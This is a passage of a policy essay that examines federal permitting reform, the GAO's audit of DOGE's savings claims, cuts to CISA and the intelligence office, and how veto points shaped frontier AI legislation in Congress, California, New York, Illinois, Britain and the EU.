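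These figures describe what agencies are allowed to do, not how long a typical review now takes. The department finished one environmental assessment, a shorter kind of study, in 14 days. But Ted Boling, a permitting lawyer, told E&E News in *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* that the government hadn't released enough solid data to show whether permitting as a whole had sped up.

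Environmental reviews were already getting faster before the cuts, under the old rules, when agencies had more staff. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline and page limits. C3 News Magazine, citing the council, reports that the share of statements finished within two years rose from 29 percent before that law to 39 percent after it. The Clean Air Task Force (2026) found that page limits had a real but modest effect on energy projects, since 35 percent of impact statements were still longer than 300 pages.

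Bagley (2026) reviews the evidence on permitting in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* and concludes that federal permitting laws substantially hinder infrastructure construction, but that nobody can reliably say by how much. Projects differ in too many ways, and studies can't count the ones that developers never proposed. Even if Congress repealed the laws, officials might still do much of what the laws now require.

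He thinks most of the cost comes from fear of lawsuits. The laws require agencies to "consider" effects but don't define how much consideration is enough, so agencies and developers keep adding studies in case a judge wants more. The laws also trigger one another. A developer who puts gravel in a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit triggers NEPA, the law on historic places and sometimes the law on endangered species.

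If he is right, withdrawing CEQ's rules should have done little by itself, because people can still sue under the statutes. A 14-day review might be easier to challenge in court. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* should have done more, because it told judges to defer more to agencies on what a review must cover. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026) credits the administration's progress to that decision and to another that denied CEQ the power to issue binding rules.

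### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress then changed the statutes themselves. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades. Unions and the clean energy industry supported the act, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. It received only two more Senate votes than the 60 needed to end a filibuster, on an unpopular subject and with a change of control only weeks away.

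The law sets deadlines for nearly every stage of a NEPA review and punishes officials who miss them. If an important permitting agency remains behind schedule for long enough, the law bars its head from traveling more than 25 miles from headquarters. CISA and the agencies covered by the early AI laws faced no such penalty when they missed Congress's deadlines.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) objects that the law doesn't accept a shortage of staff or money as an excuse for missing deadlines. Agencies can cite only events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns longer than two weeks, and must prove them by clear and convincing evidence. The federation wants Congress to pay for enough staff to meet the deadlines. Bagley doubts time limits because they don't reduce the risk of losing in court, so an agency that hurries may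 only move the delay to the lawsuit.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by renaming the U.S. Digital Service, the White House technology team. Elon Musk led it until May 2025. Trump also set up a temporary organization alongside it, which let DOGE hire without the usual open competition, and told every agency to form its own DOGE team.

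The Pentagon had struggled to hire Jack Cable, but DOGE placed young engineers in agencies within days. So a president who wants to avoid the hiring rules can do so, though DOGE used that freedom mainly to make cuts.

DOGE also wanted quick access to government data. In March 2025 a federal judge barred its staff from Social Security records that could identify individuals, because DOGE hadn't shown why they needed them. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in June. In a report, House Oversight Democrats, who were political opponents of DOGE, accused its staff of breaking security protocols when they accessed data.

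DOGE needed no special procedure to cancel contracts, because federal purchasing rules already let the government end a contract whenever that is in its interest. Grants were harder to cancel, and several judges found cancellations unlawful. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court sent disputes over research grants to a different court, which can award money but generally can't restore a grant.

DOGE published its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026 they totaled $215 billion, of which about $110 billion came from contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) checked that part.

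| | DOGE's claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | DOGE followed its stated method for $16.8 billion |
| Grants | $49.2 billion | Too little information to check the method for 96 percent |
| Leases | $113 million | The listed leases add up to $53.5 million, and $15.3 million of that came from leases the government was already ending |

According to the newsletter The Preamble, DOGE's stated method for calculating savings was to take a contract's maximum value and subtract what the government had already committed. If a contract allowed up to $100 million and an agency had committed $40 million, cancelling it would count as $60 million saved, even if the agency expected to spend only $5 million more.

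Some of the savings DOGE claimed never happened. It counted $1.7 billion from a contract for computer services at military hospitals and clinics that the Defense Department never cancelled or reduced. According to ABC News' *DOGE's claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026), GAO found $27.4 billion in claimed savings that nobody had carried out and another $7.2 billion that DOGE had not identified. An earlier Politico analysis, summarized by Gizmodo, put the real savings on contracts at about $1.4 billion when DOGE was claiming $52.8 billion.

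GAO didn't produce a verified total of DOGE's savings, and DOGE didn't answer its questions. Federal commitments on contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to $2.04 trillion in 2025. That increase doesn't support savings on the scale DOGE reported, though cancellations might still reduce spending in later years, and spending might have risen faster without them.

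The two Democratic senators who requested the audit called DOGE "slapdash and deceptive" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. The record on leases supports "slapdash". In March 2025 DOGE listed 679 leases as ended, but it later removed 415 of them because the government had decided to keep the offices. A slower check might have caught this before anyone told the landlords. Quick cancellations also make partners wary of the next contract, as Sitaraman warned.

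The firings followed a similar course. In February 2025 the personnel office told agencies to dismiss probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a job, and agencies fired about 25,000. The next month judges ordered agencies to reinstate many of them, and in April the Supreme Court paused one of those orders. In September a judge ruled that the original instruction had been unlawful but didn't order the workers' reinstatement because so much had changed since.

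### CISA

CISA lost almost a third of its staff without gaining much freedom from procedure, so it comes closer than most agencies to showing what cuts do on their own. Administration officials who defended the cuts said the agency had strayed from protecting networks into policing speech about elections, but the staff losses went well beyond that work. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating a Chinese break-in at American telephone companies.

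CISA also went without a permanent director. Trump nominated Sean Plankey in March 2025, and for 13 months senators used holds to keep the nomination from a vote. A hold is a senator's notice that they will object to quick approval. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wanted CISA to publish a report on the security of telephone networks. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, was unhappy about a Coast Guard contract with a shipbuilder in his state. Neither objection had much to do with Plankey's ability to run the agency.

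A veto point therefore added to a loss of capacity that the administration had chosen. The veto was weak because a simple majority can end debate on a nominee, but doing so takes up Senate floor time, and Republican leaders evidently had other priorities. The same Senate moved much faster on Jay Clayton's nomination as director of national intelligence. He had his hearing on July 15, 2026, and senators expected to vote on him about two weeks later.

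CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents is late, but the agency shared the lead on the AI framework that officials say they finished on time. A smaller agency can evidently still meet a deadline that the White House cares about, though it is harder for outsiders to see what work it dropped to do so. CISA's September 2026 hiring plan suggests that its leaders thought the cuts had gone too far or had removed the wrong people.

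### The intelligence office and the inspectors general

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because spy agencies had failed to share what they knew. The office had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. By late July it was little more than half its original size. The exact staff count is classified, so these figures come from congressional aides and from data the administration gave Congress.

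Many of those who left had been on loan and went back to their home agencies, so the government kept some of their skills. The counterterrorism centre stayed largely intact, but the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of all the agencies on large questions, lost senior officers who covered Russia, China and Europe. Clayton now runs both this smaller office and the White House task force on AI.

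The CIA had stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments, including some on the war with Iran. The Miami Herald's *Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, traces the quarrel to early 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, took tighter control of the president's daily intelligence briefing, removed two CIA officers who led the council, and set up a group to look for political bias in the agencies. The CIA thought the group was reckless with secrets, and Gabbard's officials accused the CIA of withholding them. A spokeswoman for her office said the two agencies still worked together every day.

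The quarrel began before most of the cuts, so a shortage of staff can't have started it. It also weakens the idea that putting somebody in charge is enough to solve a shared problem. Gabbard had a statutory job, a large staff and a seat in the cabinet, and she still couldn't make the CIA cooperate. Koskinen, whose departments shared a goal, got cooperation without any of these.

Inspectors general are the auditors inside each department. On January 24, 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. One was the health department's inspector general, whose office had examined the failure of the first COVID-19 test. In September a federal judge ruled that the firings were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and fire them again 30 days later. Congress had designed the notice requirement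 as a safeguard, but it didn't stop the firings, and violating it had little consequence for the president.

The firings also weaken the evidence on whether the cuts did harm, because inspectors general produce many of the audits that would show it. DOGE ignored GAO's questions, and the government hasn't published good figures on permitting. Any comparison of agencies before and after the cuts therefore has a worse record for the later period.

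### Cleaner comparisons

Even with good records, the comparison would mix the effects of several changes. Staff and procedure changed together, the courts changed the law on environmental reviews, and the new president had different priorities. Reviews under the new procedures will also look fast in early figures, whatever the procedures did, because the slow ones are still going. A review that started in mid-2025 and has already finished can't have taken more than about 18 months.

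Cutting everything at once was an odd way to fix the problem Pahlka describes. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, an interview, she says government lost capacity mostly by letting rules pile up, and that deliberately undoing some of them would restore it. New Jersey, for example, has 7,119 pages of rules on unemployment insurance. But she thinks everything else depends on a working civil service, and warns against reforms that bring mass turnover with each president and "a culture of fear". On her account, the administration was right to remove procedures but damaged the workforce that would have used the new freedom.

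She doesn't oppose cuts in principle. She recalls a senior Air Force leader telling her that his department would work better on half its budget, because small cuts across the board make everyone cut the wrong things. Defenders of DOGE could make the same argument, but it requires someone to choose what to keep, and agencies dismissed probationary workers because they were easy to fire, regardless of their jobs.

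That arbitrariness could be useful to researchers. An office that happened to hire many people in 2024 lost more of its staff than a similar office that hired few. If both kept the same procedures, a difference in how quickly they work would be decent evidence of how staffing affects speed. The court orders that brought some workers back would complicate the comparison, but it would still be useful.

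The deadlines Congress set for environmental reviews in 2023 are a cleaner test of the effect of procedure, because they came before the cuts. Reviews did get somewhat shorter, but Congress had also provided about $1 billion for them in 2022, much of it for staff, so procedure was not the only thing that changed.

In 2025 the Interior Department promised to approve oil, gas and mining projects within a month, while agencies stopped approving wind projects altogether. The same environmental laws applied to both, and the workforce was much the same. The difference came from what the president wanted, and it was larger than any effect researchers have measured from page limits or deadlines.

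The new permitting law may eventually provide the best test. It gives every agency the same deadlines, but some have lost many more of their reviewers than others. If the depleted agencies keep up, the case that procedure is the main constraint becomes much stronger. If they fall behind, or meet the deadlines and then lose in court, the cause could be too few staff or, as Bagley expects, the continuing threat of lawsuits. Researchers would need to read the judges' reasons to tell which.

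## Comparisons with the states, Britain and the European Union

Comparing federal agencies reveals little about veto points, because they all work under the same Congress and president. The American states, Britain and the European Union have different veto points, and since about 2023 all of them have had to decide what to do about the most capable AI models. If veto points explain who acts, governments with fewer of them should have acted sooner or gone further.

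### A moratorium that a majority rejected

Congress's most decisive vote on AI left AI regulation to the states. In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) quotes the text, which would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". Under the doctrine of preemption, federal laws often override state laws that conflict with them. Hung objects that the moratorium would have suspended state laws even if they conflicted with no federal law, and would have put no federal rules in their place.

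The Senate's milder version would only have kept states that regulate AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). The weekend before the vote, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn worked out a further compromise, but Blackburn then backed out (Reason, *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cantwell had called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The amendment passed 99–1 on July 1, 2025, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

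The filibuster didn't cause this result, because the moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which opponents can't filibuster. The Senate passed the rest of the bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Supporters of the moratorium therefore needed only 50 senators and Vance, but they couldn't get them. The 99–1 count exaggerates the opposition, since senators have little reason to vote for a measure they can see will lose, and even Cruz voted to strike it.

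The White House tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which does need 60 votes to end debate. That attempt had stalled by early December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, described both sides as "kind of dug in", according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, a month after declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order tells the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it finds most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money, much as they would have under the Senate's abandoned version. The order also asks White House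 advisers to draft a statute that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

The administration still needed that statute because a president can't cancel a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed very few AI statutes for a state law to conflict with. It is also hard to argue that a state's rules unfairly burden business elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

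In March 2026 Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill to void the order, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026). The bill went to a committee that the president's party controlled. The states kept legislating. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models just over a week after Trump signed the order, and Illinois's governor signed one seven months later.

### The federal bills of 2026

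Opinion in Washington shifted in 2026. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted the next day that they hadn't formally introduced it.

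The draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all found reasons to oppose it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The White House offered to back laws on children's online safety, AI copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks in return for support for preemption, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026).

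In July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, and its single national standard would replace state rules on the same subjects (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The same day, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to give the government a clear power to shut a model down. They complained that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

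The broadest bill was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits.

| Bill | What it would do | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Bill on Commerce's AI testing unit | Put the unit into law and authorize its funding | Passed the House Science Committee, June 25 |
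| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Regulate frontier developers, fund research and training, block some state laws for three years | Discussion draft, June 4 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers | Introduced July 23; still in committee in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to shut down their systems, and let Homeland Security order it | Introduced July 23 |
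| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development, create a Department of AI | Introduced in September |

The details of the first bill come from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the committees handling the third. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week the House passed a bill on who pays for the power that data centres use, but St. George expected no early vote on AI regulation (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026). Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any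 bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, lapses.

The Senate's 60-vote rule can explain this record only indirectly, because the House bills stopped in the House, where a simple majority can pass a bill. House leaders may not have wanted to spend time on bills that would fail in the Senate. But the FRONTIER Act also had few working weeks left, because its sponsors introduced it in late July of an election year.

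State laws had also made it harder for Congress to agree on a federal one. Once California had its own rules, a member who wanted strict regulation could lose them by voting for a weak federal standard that overrode them. In the gridlock model's terms, the status quo was no longer an absence of regulation.

The main obstacle to AI bills will change in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that new bills will have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Londono hopes this will produce a modest law, but it could equally produce no law at all.

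### California, New York and Illinois

Every governor can veto bills, and every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers, so state bills face most of the same stages as federal bills. But California, New York and Illinois have nothing like the Senate's 60-vote rule, and Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states when those states passed their laws on frontier models.

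In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did some California Democrats in Congress, but both chambers passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it hasn't overridden one in more than 40 years.

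If legislators know what a governor will accept, they have no reason to pass a bill he will veto. Newsom kept his position on SB 1047 largely to himself, so Wiener had to guess. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around transparency, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

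SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn of dangers. Wiener had dropped the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes that were in the vetoed bill. The veto therefore delayed legislation by a year and removed most of the bill's force, but it did not stop California from passing a law.

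Governor Kathy Hochul of New York got a similar result without a veto. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and she signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

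Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day and resembles the other two but goes further on audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Newsom's 2024 veto had blocked such a requirement in California.

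SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, partly because the statute defines which companies it covers. Congress left that question to CISA in the cyber reporting law, and CISA still hasn't issued its rule. California's task was easier because it needed to identify only a handful of AI developers. But legislators can avoid some procedure by making the hard choices in the statute.

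These laws don't show that fewer veto points lead to action, because most other states have nearly the same institutions and no comparable law. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 AI bills of all kinds from the 50 states for combinations of conditions that went with many bills or few. Activity was high in Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and in wealthy states with Democratic governors. California, New York and Illinois belong to both groups. Activity was low in Republican-leaning states and in poorer or Republican-governed states with older populations.

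Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, while others don't want to. Because the states' institutions are so alike, veto points could hardly explain the pattern. But the study counts bills introduced, which a legislator can do without anyone else's agreement, so it can't show how many bills a governor or a hostile chamber later stopped.

### Britain

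Britain has few veto players. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass what it wants, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently. Large and rapid changes are therefore possible under Tsebelis's theory.

Britain moved quickly at first. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June and hired researchers from leading AI companies. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. It tests models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

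But the United States announced its own institute in the same week of November 2023. Neither government needed a new statute, so having fewer veto players gave Britain no advantage at this step. Britain's £100 million for its institute was more than ten times the American institute's reported first budget, though the two sums may cover different periods. The British institute kept working after Labour won the 2024 election and still publishes research on frontier models, while the American one has stopped. Money and steady support from ministers explain this difference better than veto points do.

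The second part of the record is harder to reconcile with the theory. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won a majority of 174 seats in July 2024, and the King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim. More than two years later, Britain has no frontier AI statute. Ministers never introduced a bill for anyone to veto. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they were holding it back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. They also faced a bitter dispute over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work.

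The institute can therefore warn about a model but can't order a company to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two models offline in one evening, even though the US government has many veto points.

### The European Union

By most counts the European Union has more veto players than the United States. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which must then pass both the elected Parliament and the Council, where the 27 member governments vote. The Council usually needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A theory based on veto players would predict small changes and long delays.

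The AI Act took just over three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as some systems that score people on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and Parliament added such rules in June 2023. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for a voluntary code instead. Together they had nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the act.

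The negotiators compromised the next month. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The slow process helped in this case, because a law passed in 2022 would probably have left out the models that now worry people most.

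The high-risk rules had been due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027 or August 2028, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a delay in May 2026. No veto player had blocked the rules. The delay was partly due to a shortage of capacity, as European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to follow, and some governments hadn't named the authorities that would enforce the act. It also reflected a change in how much regulation Europe wanted, and more than forty European companies had asked for a pause.

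The institutions took three years to agree on the act but six months to agree on the delay. They had a strong reason to hurry because the rules would have applied automatically if anyone had blocked the change.

### Predictions and outcomes

The table sets each record beside what Tsebelis's theory would lead one to expect.

| Government | Who must agree to a law | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
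| Congress | House, 60 senators, president | No law without broad agreement | No frontier AI law, but the bills stopped before a floor vote, and a majority rejected the moratorium |
| California, New York, Illinois | Two chambers and a governor, all of one party | New laws that suit the governor | Laws in 2025 and 2026, weakened in two states to satisfy the governor |
| Most other states | Two chambers and a governor | Laws wherever the three agree | Little on frontier models, often because few legislators wanted it |
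| Britain | The majority in the Commons | Large changes possible | A well-funded institute, no frontier AI law |
| European Union | Commission, Parliament, a large majority of governments | Small, slow changes | A broad law in just over three years, then a quick delay |

The theory holds that having few veto players makes change possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the British case doesn't strictly contradict it. Britain does contradict reformers who expect action to follow once the obstacles are gone. The European case is harder to reconcile with the theory. A defender could say that the European players' views were close together, since distance matters as well as number. That may be true, but the evidence for it is mostly that they passed the law. Without a separate measure of how far apart the players were, the theory can explain any outcome after the fact.

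Party control is the strongest rival explanation inside the United States. Democrats governed all three states that passed these laws, and Denford and colleagues found the same pattern for AI bills generally. But party control fits other cases less well. In Britain, a left-of-centre government with a huge majority did nothing comparable, and half the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are Republicans.

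Where the industry is based may also matter. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the law he signed was lighter than the one later passed in Illinois, where no leading frontier developer has its headquarters. The EU mostly regulates American companies. France grew more cautious about regulation as its own developer, Mistral, became important, and Britain has Google DeepMind and wants more investment. Governments seem to write lighter rules when their own economies have more at stake, but five or six cases are weak evidence for a general pattern.

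The record of lobbying is consistent with the theory. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* puts reported spending at $6.5 million for Meta and $3.35 million for Google. That spending did little to help pass the moratorium, which Google and the trade group TechNet wanted. Companies had more success weakening or stopping bills, as with SB 1047. The theory would predict this, since stopping a bill takes an ally at only one veto point. The companies were also divided, with Anthropic supporting SB 53.

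There are too few cases to separate these causes from one another. California, New York and Illinois are governed by the same party, are relatively wealthy and have no 60-vote rule, so their laws support all three explanations equally. The cases also influenced one another. New York's legislators rewrote their bill to resemble California's, and the federal bills were partly a response to the state laws. If The Guardian's account is right, Britain's inaction was partly a response to Washington, so it is not an independent test of what a government with few veto players does.
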